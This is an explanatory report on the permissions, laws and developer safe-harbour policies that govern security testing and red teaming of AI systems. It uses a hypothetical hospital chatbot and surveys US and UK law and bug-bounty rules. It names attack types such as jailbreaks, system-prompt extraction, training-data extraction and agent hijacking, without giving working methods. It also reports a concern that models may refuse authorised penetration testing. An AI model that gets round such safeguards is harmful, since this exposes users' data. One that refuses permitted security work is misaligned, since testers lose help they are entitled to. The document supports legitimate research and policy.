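# Rules for security testing of AI systems: permission, conduct, test environments and evidence of compliance

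## What does it mean to authorise a security test of an AI system?

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system to find its flaws, so that someone can fix them before a hostile attacker uses them. A flaw is any unwanted behaviour worth reporting, such as a chatbot giving one customer's records to another or recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. Testers may work for the company that made the system, for an outside firm or for themselves, and the messages they send can look exactly like a criminal's. Permission is much of what distinguishes a tester from a criminal, and in many countries it also affects whether the tester has broken computer-misuse law.

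Authorisation is permission to test, given by someone with the right to give it. For an ordinary website, that person is usually easy to find. But an AI product often combines a model from one company, instructions and data from another, and computers from a third. Each company can consent only to testing of its own part.

### What people have meant by "red teaming"

The industry's usual name for adversarial testing is red teaming. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security later adopted it. A 2023 US executive order on AI mentions red-teaming eight times. The core of the order's definition remains in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which describes organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled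 conditions and with the developers' help. The definition does not specify who does the testing, what they may attack or what happens to the results.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed 104 research papers and six publicised red-teaming exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4 and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They found no agreed definition of red teaming. In two of the exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Elsewhere, crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found bad behaviour, but none led the company to hold the model back, and only half resulted in published examples. Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming useful, but wrote that offering it as a cure for every risk came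 close to "security theater". They could see only what companies chose to publish, and developers have long since replaced the models tested, so the survey is best read as a record of past practice.

Some of the confusion has since cleared. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) separates tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it, including the people who use it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the 2024 survey, points out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is AI or ordinary software. It argues that testers should treat the whole system as the target and borrow the written agreements that cybersecurity teams already use.

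Definitions of red teaming still conflict. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes it in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party evaluation and as one part of a wider testing process. Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, took a broader view in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper that includes attacks by developers on their own models and by companies on the products they deploy. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes the practice as fragmented and short on standard methods. The disagreement matters to lawmakers because, as the Georgetown research centre CSET warns in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, a legal duty to "red team" without a shared definition is wide open to interpretation. A tester who needs permission has the more practical problem of working out who owns the target.

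### Three different targets

Testing a model means sending it hostile inputs to see whether its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from doing harm) work. The developer made the model and sets the terms of its use, so the developer has to agree to the test.

Testing a product built on a model, such as a chatbot, also covers the instructions that the deploying organisation wrote, the documents the chatbot can look up, the tools it can use and the login page. A flaw may be in any one of these or arise only from how they work together. Several companies may have to agree to the test.

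Using a model to test somebody else's computers is different from testing the model, because the AI is the tool. A researcher who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to look for security holes in a company's web server is testing the server, so the consent that matters is the server owner's.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from deliberately bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's own products, for instance by jailbreaking (prompting a model to ignore its restrictions), without Anthropic's prior authorisation. A separate clause prohibits looking for vulnerabilities in other people's systems without the system owner's authorisation. Some legitimate security work triggers real-time safeguards, so a firm with written authorisation from its client may still have to apply to Anthropic for adjusted access. Anthropic's approval does not replace the client's authorisation to test its systems.

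### The hospital's chatbot

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot for booking appointments and asking about their medicines. The hospital wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the appointment system. A developer supplies the model, and a cloud company runs the computers. A researcher independent of all three suspects that a patient could use chat messages to make the chatbot reveal other people's bookings. The researcher asks the hospital for permission to try, and the hospital agrees in writing.

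The letter covers only what the hospital controls: its instructions to the chatbot, its own accounts and its side of the link to the appointment system. It doesn't cover the model. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products that incorporate Claude, and to customers who get Claude through a cloud provider. If the model is Claude, the researcher typing into the hospital's chat window counts as a user and needs Anthropic's authorisation to attempt a jailbreak. Lawyers might argue over whether Anthropic's terms bind someone who never signed anything with it, but Anthropic can restrict access in the meantime, and the hospital may be the one that loses access.

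A hospital that uses an OpenAI model faces this difficulty more directly. OpenAI's standard business contract (May 2025 version) makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, and the customer promises not to let end users bypass safety mitigations. A hospital that signs the researcher's letter may therefore be breaking its own contract, and OpenAI can then limit or suspend the service, sometimes without notice. The contract normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a customer who has broken this clause loses that protection.

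It is not always clear whose permission a test needs. A hospital can presumably authorise an attempt to bypass an instruction it wrote, such as one telling the system to discuss only the caller's appointments. But the same message may also test the developer's safeguards, and the researcher often can't tell from the chat window whether the instruction or the safeguards failed, so it is safer to ask the developer as well.

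Developers do give such permission, usually for targets they choose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites outsiders to report flaws. Accepted participants get free access to a version of the model and look for jailbreaks that work across a wide range of requests. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, and anyone who tests certain connections between a model and outside tools must also follow the terms of the companies behind those tools. Neither the developer nor the hospital can consent for the other, and the developer cannot consent for the firm that sells the hospital its appointment software.

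Cloud hosts also have rules, which vary a good deal. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* cover its generative AI services as well as its ordinary cloud. Microsoft encourages attempts to break out of an AI system's boundaries, including the restrictions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives the model). It forbids any contact with other customers' data and extraction of the model itself. So a researcher might have the host's encouragement for an attack and still lack the developer's authorisation.

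AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without asking, but not on AWS's own services. It requires a request form before a "red team" exercise, so whether the hospital has to submit one may depend on what it calls its test. If the hospital had put its chatbot inside AWS's managed service for contact centres, it could not have run any security tests on that service, according to AWS's *Load and penetration testing*.

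The other parties can permit very little. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model, usually by agreement with the developer, and it can't pass on more permission than it received. An independent researcher has no authority to permit testing. A regulator can encourage testing, and may be able to order or supervise it where a statute gives it the power, but its encouragement does not exempt testers from the criminal law. Ofcom noted in 2024 that making or possessing child sexual abuse material was a crime in the UK, so firms could not directly test whether a model would produce it without risking prosecution. An owner's consent would not have removed that risk.

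### Writing the permission down

The scope of an authorisation is the written list of systems, methods and dates it covers. For the hospital, the scope might be two weeks of testing in March, with messages typed by hand into a test copy of the chatbot filled with invented patient records. Using invented records also avoids breaking OpenAI's rule that customers may not put protected health information through its services unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum.

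Rules of engagement are the agreed terms of one test: the scope, the limits, whom to contact and when to stop. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as also giving the test team authority to carry out the defined activities without further permissions. This works when the people who sign control everything in the scope. The hospital doesn't, so the developer also has to sign or have agreed separately.

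Sinha and colleagues list what each side owes the other. The organisation under test sets out the scope and the results it wants, gives reasonable legal protection, and lets the testers publish after a grace period. The testers stay within the agreed bounds and report what they find. In a review cited by Sinha and colleagues, none of the 99 papers on AI red teaming described a pre-engagement stage, when the two sides would settle these terms. Academic papers often leave out paperwork, so this doesn't prove that nobody asked permission, but it does suggest that few researchers thought it worth reporting.

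An AI test needs more detail than the older templates provide. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, by the research group TAIRC, recommends recording the model version, the system's instructions, its connected tools, its memory and the date of access, because a change to any of them can mean that the result no longer describes the system patients use. It also recommends that the rules name a person who can halt the test and state in advance whether a tester who confirms a severe flaw may keep exploring it. The hospital's researcher could easily need that last rule if the chatbot can cancel a stranger's appointment, where one demonstration on an invented patient is enough.

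A code of conduct, by contrast, sets duties that a group of testers must follow in every test, whoever the client is. Microsoft's document is closer to a code of conduct than its title suggests, because it applies to everyone who tests on the company's cloud and nobody negotiates it for individual jobs.

Some organisations prefer to make a general promise in advance. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith research from lawsuits, account bans or both, on stated conditions. Good-faith research is testing done to improve security or safety and designed to avoid harm. IBM treats research that follows its policy as authorised and undertakes to make that known if a third party sues the researcher, but it can't prevent the lawsuit. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, announced an AI research safe harbour in January 2026 that has the same limit. SecurityBrief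 UK reported that it covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the hospital adopted it, the researcher would have no new protection from the model's developer.

### How AI tests differ from penetration tests

Much of this vocabulary comes from penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's consent. A penetration tester who finds a badly configured server can usually reproduce the fault for the owner, but a language model's outputs vary from run to run, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise testers to plan for randomness, for example with randomised tests. In practice this takes many attempts, and the rules of engagement have to specify how many, particularly on a cloud like Microsoft's that forbids automated testing with heavy traffic.

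The variation also limits what a result can prove. If the researcher fails to extract another patient's booking, someone else or another method may still succeed. If the researcher succeeds, the hospital learns that the leak is possible, but not how often it would happen to ordinary patients. NIST kept these two questions separate in a pilot programme that TAIRC describes. In that programme, 51 red teamers tried to make applications break set rules, while a separate field test examined something closer to normal use.

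Many AI flaws aren't security bugs either. For example, a chatbot can tell a patient to double a dose without anyone having broken into anything. Sinha and colleagues observe that traditional security testing deals mainly with harm to organisations, whereas an AI system can also harm its users or the public. They recommend bringing in experts on the harm in question, which for the hospital probably means a pharmacist. People may also disagree about whether an output is a failure. Of the 104 papers in the 2024 survey, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that the survey classed as universally rejected, such as leaks of private data. To get a usable result, the hospital has to write down what counts as a failure before the test starts.

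Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. In ordinary software, that is often one company, which can often fix the flaw with a small change to the code. AI flaws can be harder to contain. Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data and reported it to OpenAI. According to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI acted only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after first notifying the company; it then made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented.

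Some flaws have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers, with little progress on a defence. For such cases, Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure periods and involving more parties, within cybersecurity's existing disclosure system. Others want separate disclosure centres for AI because they think it differs too much from ordinary software. Neither arrangement would help the hospital's researcher much if the letter of permission mentions only the hospital. The hospital can correct its own instructions, but it can't retrain the model and may not know which other developers' models share the flaw.

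## Is it legal to test an AI model without permission?

A researcher who sends hostile messages to a public chatbot without permission has probably broken the developer's terms of use. This alone is unlikely to be a crime in the United States. The answer is less certain in the United Kingdom, because the main computer-misuse offence has no exception for good intentions. In both countries, the legal risk rises if the chatbot reveals data the researcher had no right to see. Producing some outputs is a crime even for a tester the developer has hired.

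### Access "without authorization" in US law

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. An outsider who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorisation, while someone who uses a legitimate login to get information they aren't entitled to exceeds authorised access. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including the servers behind a chatbot, but it never defines "authorization".

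For years prosecutors argued that people could exceed their access simply by breaking a written rule about how to use a computer. Lower courts disagreed until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court overturned his computer-fraud conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren's login opened the database to him, so searching it for a bad reason did not exceed his access. He would have exceeded it if he had used the login to reach a part of the system that was closed to him. The majority also thought the prosecution's reading would make criminals of a great many ordinary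 people, such as employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close a gate, or whether a contract or policy can too. This is the question that matters most to AI testers.

### Prompting a public chatbot against its terms

A developer that lets anyone open an account has given the public access to the chat window. Its ban on jailbreaking limits what account holders may type there, much as Van Buren's department limited the reasons for which he could run a search. On that view, a researcher who gets the model to produce an insult or bad medical advice has only broken a contract. The text didn't exist until the model generated it, so it is hard to describe as a file that the developer had put off limits.

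Stored information is a harder case. Suppose the researcher who suspected the hospital's booking chatbot had never asked for a letter, and the chatbot displayed a stranger's appointment. The researcher was entitled to use the chat window but not to see that record, and a prosecutor could argue that the record lay behind a closed gate. The defence would reply that there was no gate, because the hospital had connected the chatbot to every patient's bookings and relied on written instructions to stop it from showing them to other people. *Van Buren* doesn't settle whether an instruction that a model usually follows is more like a password or a staff policy, so a court would have to decide.

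Companies have already used anti-hacking law in civil suits over the prompting of AI systems. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used prompts to extract the chatbot's system prompt. The suit relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A complaint doesn't establish what the law is, and a company accused of taking a rival's trade secrets is in a very different position from a good-faith researcher. Still, a hostile developer could make the same claim against a researcher.

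A tester faces greater legal risk once the owner has expressly withdrawn permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the Act by continuing to gather data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Ignoring Facebook's terms of use would not by itself have broken the Act. The decision is older than *Van Buren*, but a tester who opens a new account after the developer has closed the old one may face a similar risk.

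If the tester has only broken a contract, the developer can close the account or sue, but it generally has to prove a loss to win substantial damages. The tester cannot be imprisoned for breach of contract. Unauthorised access can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit or both, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal law that also lets private parties sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000.

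### The Justice Department's promise

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would no longer bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make products and their users safer. Someone who finds a security flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. The department also said it would not prosecute people merely for breaking a website's terms of service, for instance by embellishing a dating profile.

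It is unclear how much AI research counts as "security" research. Trying to make the hospital's chatbot leak bookings plainly does, but checking whether it gives worse advice to patients with foreign names may not. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how it would treat AI systems, and offered companies its own safe harbour after the department gave no further guidance. HackerOne sells bug bounties and so has an interest in more testing, but the department itself has acknowledged a gap in protection for AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group.

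The researcher studying biased advice would probably avoid federal charges anyway, because of the department's statement about terms of service. But the policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors. A defendant can't enforce it in court, and the department can withdraw it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or stop a company from suing.

### What AI researchers asked of the Copyright Office

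Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A person can violate it without making an illegal copy. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions, and security researchers already have one.

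In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers petitioned for an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, including problems such as discrimination and inaccuracy as well as security. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported them. The Justice Department and members of Congress also sent letters calling for protection. The Librarian acknowledged the value of such testing but refused the exemption.

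The Copyright Office refused the exemption because it did not think the most common testing methods broke section 1201, according to Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Office named jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a suspension, and getting past limits on how quickly a user can send requests. This reasoning pleased the petition's supporters. Researchers who used only these methods needed no exemption, and they could cite the Office's reasoning if a company threatened them with section 1201.

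Even Geiger and Chopra, who were on the petitioners' side, considered the outcome only a partial victory. An exemption would have been a rule, whereas a court may disagree with the Office's explanation. The explanation also doesn't cover every method. A researcher who breaks encryption to study a model's biases may still be liable, because the existing exemption is for security work. Nor does the explanation affect other statutes. The Office saw no section 1201 problem in opening a new account after a suspension, but *Power Ventures* suggests that doing so could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

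The next round of exemptions is due in 2027. It is unclear whether anyone has petitioned for one covering AI research. Given why the last petition failed, a new one would presumably need examples of researchers who held back because of encryption or some other digital lock, not just because they feared being banned for breaking the terms of use.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do anything with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt needn't succeed or do any damage, and the maximum sentence is two years. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does.

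Good motives are not a legal defence for testing a system without permission. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for running a simple security test on a charity's tsunami appeal website. He had donated money through the site and then begun to worry that it was fraudulent. The court fined him £400, although the test had caused no damage.

Permission to view some data does not include permission to view other data. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that an American Express employee who was allowed to view the customer accounts assigned to her acted without authority when she opened others. A patient who prompts a hospital chatbot to reveal a stranger's booking is in much the same position.

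It is less certain whether jailbreaking is illegal when it yields only newly generated text. The developer has consented to people using the chatbot, and a tester could argue that the terms restrict only how they use it. But those terms are also evidence of what the developer agreed to, and a British court does not have to follow *Van Buren*. The prosecution must prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorised, which is easier if the tester had read a clause forbidding this kind of test. Prosecutors must also consider whether a charge would be in the public interest, which may help a careful researcher but is not a protection they can rely on.

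Security companies have campaigned for years for a statutory defence, and the government began a review of the Act in 2021. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within agreed safeguards. Until Parliament enacts a defence, testers in the UK still need consent. If the defence covers only "vulnerabilities", people who study biased or dangerous advice will face the same uncertainty as under the US policy.

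### Content that is a crime to produce

Consent decides most computer-misuse cases, but it doesn't remove the risk of prosecution that Ofcom described in 2024 for tests involving child sexual abuse imagery. A developer's own staff face the same risk as outside testers. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet states that UK law bans creating, possessing or distributing such images, whether or not AI made them.

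Official sources differ on how far the law prevents testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says that making or possessing the material is illegal "in all contexts", and that most companies have fallen back on indirect and imperfect tests. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written for Parliament, says more cautiously that companies are either legally blocked from testing or face significant legal risk. The memorandum's description is probably better, because it also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and the offences allow different defences.

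US law recently diverged on one narrow point, the private possession of AI-generated abuse images. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court decision from October 2026. Judge John Z. Lee held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects a person who possesses such images at home, provided that they show no real person and never leave the house. Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind it, which date from 1969 and 2002.

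The ruling gives a company's testers very little protection. They work on company systems and share results with colleagues, so the images would not stay in anyone's home. They also can't know before sending a prompt whether the output will resemble a real child.

### The UK plan for authorised testers

To get round the problem, the British government proposed on 12 November 2025 to let "authorised testers" check, before a model is released, whether it can generate child sexual abuse material, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

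The testing provision, section 111, came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not itself permit any testing. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that may create a defence for people the Secretary of State authorises. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they can take effect. The government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026. Until it does, and then authorises someone, a developer that runs such a test has no more protection than it had before the announcement.

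Ministers have indicated who they intend to authorise. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse imagery online and has it removed. AISI expects "a small number of organisations" to be authorised. The UK government memorandum says the Secretary of State could also authorise civil servants. The Act's wording doesn't rule out independent researchers, but nothing in these documents suggests that one would be chosen. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on individual authorisations, which the Home Office regards as administrative.

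An authorised organisation could investigate whether someone had built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, and could test whether an ordinary model can produce it. Prohibited material includes child abuse imagery. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) also lists extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and the final Act includes written guides to abusing children.

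The conditions are still largely unknown. The regulations may set them directly or leave them to the Secretary of State, who could also charge fees and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The UK government wanted the option of making a breach of conditions a crime, punishable only by a fine. It promised to consult experts on how to stop images from leaking, what limits to place on the tests and how to look after the people who have to view the results. It left all this to regulations because the technology changes quickly and the conditions will be technical. That is reasonable, but it meant Parliament approved the testing in principle before anyone had written the safeguards.

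The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the offences to which the defence can apply. They all concern obscene, abusive or intimate material, and none are offences under the Computer Misuse Act. A charity with the Secretary of State's authorisation would therefore still need the developer's consent to attack a model on the developer's servers. The developer's own staff would still need the Secretary of State's authorisation to rely on the defence.

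The scheme doesn't require anyone to test, either. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supports the scheme but wants testing to be mandatory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*.

The same Act creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool built or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026. It has its own defences for work on preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services and for people helping Ofcom with its online-safety duties. If the offence comes into force before the testing regulations do, a charity that holds such a tool for research will have to qualify for one of these defences.

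### State AI bills and the researcher who uses a model as a tool

American states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who report vulnerabilities, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten creates an offence or liability for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith research that uses an AI model.

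The concern is for researchers who use a model to test somebody else's computers. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and most count cyberattacks among those risks. Disclose.io argues that this duty gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and that most of the bills give them no reason to check whether the user has permission. The model might then refuse to help a penetration tester who has a signed contract. Only a few companies are large enough to fall under these laws (New York and Massachusetts set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue), but most researchers depend on those companies' models.

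Disclose.io calls this chilling effect an inference, and the text of the bills gives it limited support. Michigan's bill, and one that has stalled in Illinois, apply to incidents that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's law and those modelled on it apply to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage. No authorised test of a company's network causes harm near that scale, and Disclose.io agrees that the bills, read literally, do not cover ordinary vulnerability research.

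Disclose.io answers that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, long before anyone gets close to causing one. That is plausible, but developers were already refusing requests for offensive hacking before legislators drafted any of these bills, so it would be difficult to tell how many refusals the laws had added. Disclose.io gives no count of refusals before and after.

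Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model and does not mention whether the computer's owner agreed to it. California's definition is narrower because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A test directed by a person is clearly outside it. An automated scanner running an authorised job overnight might lack that oversight, and the job would then fall outside the definition only if it caused too little harm.

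Connecticut is the only state that wrote authorisation into its definition of a cyberattack. Its law counts access to a computer as a cyberattack only if it is unauthorised or exceeds the permission given, and it also corrupts data or a system or makes them harder to use. A test that a company has agreed to is therefore not a cyberattack in Connecticut, however automated it is. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other legislators, but points out that it only keeps authorised tests off the list of risks for which a developer must plan. The developer can still treat such a test as misuse and close the tester's account.

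## What protection do developers promise independent testers?

The law gives independent testers little certainty, so they depend heavily on what developers promise them. A developer can promise not to sue, which is called a legal safe harbour, or not to suspend or restrict the tester's account, which is called a technical safe harbour. Developers have mostly promised not to sue, and mostly for ordinary security research, such as looking for a flaw in a login page. Testers who jailbreak a model or check it for bias have less protection, unless the developer selected them in advance.

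### The proposal of March 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It recorded whether each company had a researcher access programme, a bug bounty or a legal safe harbour, and whether it explained how it enforced its rules. Most of the companies' terms prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. Any legal protection they offered usually covered only security problems, such as breaking into an account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

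The researchers knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect anonymity, but they did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had reported that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so each suspension cost Southen money. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

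Longpre and colleagues drew this evidence from their own experience and informal conversations with peers, so it shows that companies had suspended researchers, but not how often. They acknowledged that their sample left out anyone who had been too worried to start, and they thought OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Many researchers worked on Meta's Llama 2 instead, because they could download it and test it on their own computers without risking an account.

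The fear of lawsuits also had some basis. OpenAI was then asking a court to dismiss a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, alleging in part that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Some developers invited selected researchers to test their models, sometimes with free credits. Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but objected that the companies were choosing who evaluated them. Companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get accepted.

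They proposed that developers make both a legal and a technical promise. Under the legal promise, a developer would not bring claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201 against researchers who followed its disclosure policy. It would also waive any conflicting terms of use, and it would not be the only judge of good faith. Under the technical promise, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, have outsiders review applications for access, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Both promises would cover research into any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, so a test for hate speech would have the same protection as a test for leaked passwords.

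On the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Longpre and seven co-authors announced an open letter calling for these protections. They named OpenAI and Cohere as partial exceptions among developers. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if the tester reported the results, but it made no explicit promise about lawsuits. OpenAI had read an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and the co-authors still found it unclear which activities those phrases covered.

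### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed since

In July 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty rules promised safe harbour for research into "model issues" that followed the rules. The same page excluded jailbreaks from the programme and offered no reward for them, but a researcher who found one could still be covered by the promise. To be protected, researchers had to use only their own accounts, unless OpenAI agreed otherwise, and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

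In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts, for example, attacks in which text planted by a stranger hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek, the new programme follows the rules of the older one, with some additions. If the older programme's rules still contain the 2024 promise, that promise should also cover the new one. OpenAI's general disclosure page contains no safe harbour and refers researchers to the bounty rules.

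OpenAI's public safety programme does not cover jailbreaks, but the company pays for some of them in private campaigns such as the *Bio Bug Bounty*, which concerns biological risks. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's programmes have changed more than the protection it promises testers. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's websites and applications, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In the same policy, Anthropic asks people to email it about jailbreaks, but its usage policy still requires prior authorisation to attempt one.

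In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its old disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent researchers to a public bug bounty there. The bounty's rules again exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements by a model). Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Longpre and colleagues had criticised much the same reservation two years earlier. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers keep to its guidelines, which makes an arbitrary decision less likely, but a researcher who disagrees has nobody else to appeal to. The promise covers only legal action, so Anthropic can still close a researcher's account.

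People who want Anthropic's permission to jailbreak its models can apply to its separate model-safety programme. Anthropic requires all participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement is routine for a penetration tester working for a client, but it can defeat the purpose of the research for an academic who needs to publish or wants to warn the public about a flaw.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from February 2025, repeated the finding that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. It relied on the 2024 comparison, so it does not show whether protections had changed in the year since.

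### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

Many organisations could adopt the same promise instead of each developer writing its own. HackerOne offered a standard text for ordinary software in November 2022, and in January 2026 it added a short one for AI, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

The adopting organisation first declares that it authorises good-faith AI research on its systems. The definition of such research is broad and covers testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The conditions about avoiding harm and using the results for safety are close to those in the US Justice Department's policy.

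The developer also exempts the researcher, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or acceptable-use rules that would interfere with the research. HackerOne does not define the limit. Presumably the researcher must still follow those rules when using the system for anything else.

The organisation then promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections on an AI system in scope. That should remove the threat of a section 1201 claim from the organisation itself. If somebody else takes legal action, the organisation will make it known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the organisation has the information. It does not offer to pay for a lawyer.

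HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition: withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product. Researchers who are unsure are supposed to ask first.

The statement does not promise to keep researchers' accounts open. A company that has exempted a researcher from its terms would find it awkward to ban that person for breaking them. But an automated filter may suspend the account before anyone at the company knows about the research, and the statement gives the researcher no right to get it back. It therefore provides most of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but very little of the technical safe harbour.

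### How it differs from the 2022 text

HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which is for ordinary software, protects people who access a computer "solely" to deal with a security flaw or vulnerability. The AI version omits "solely" and also covers unintended outcomes, so it protects more kinds of research.

The AI text is narrower in other respects. It calls its waiver of conflicting terms limited and promises support against outside lawsuits only if the researcher asks, while the 2022 text has neither restriction. The 2022 text also accepts research that benefits a whole class of products, whereas the AI text refers to the safety of "the AI system" and its users. The older wording therefore better fits someone who compares five developers' models to improve the whole field.

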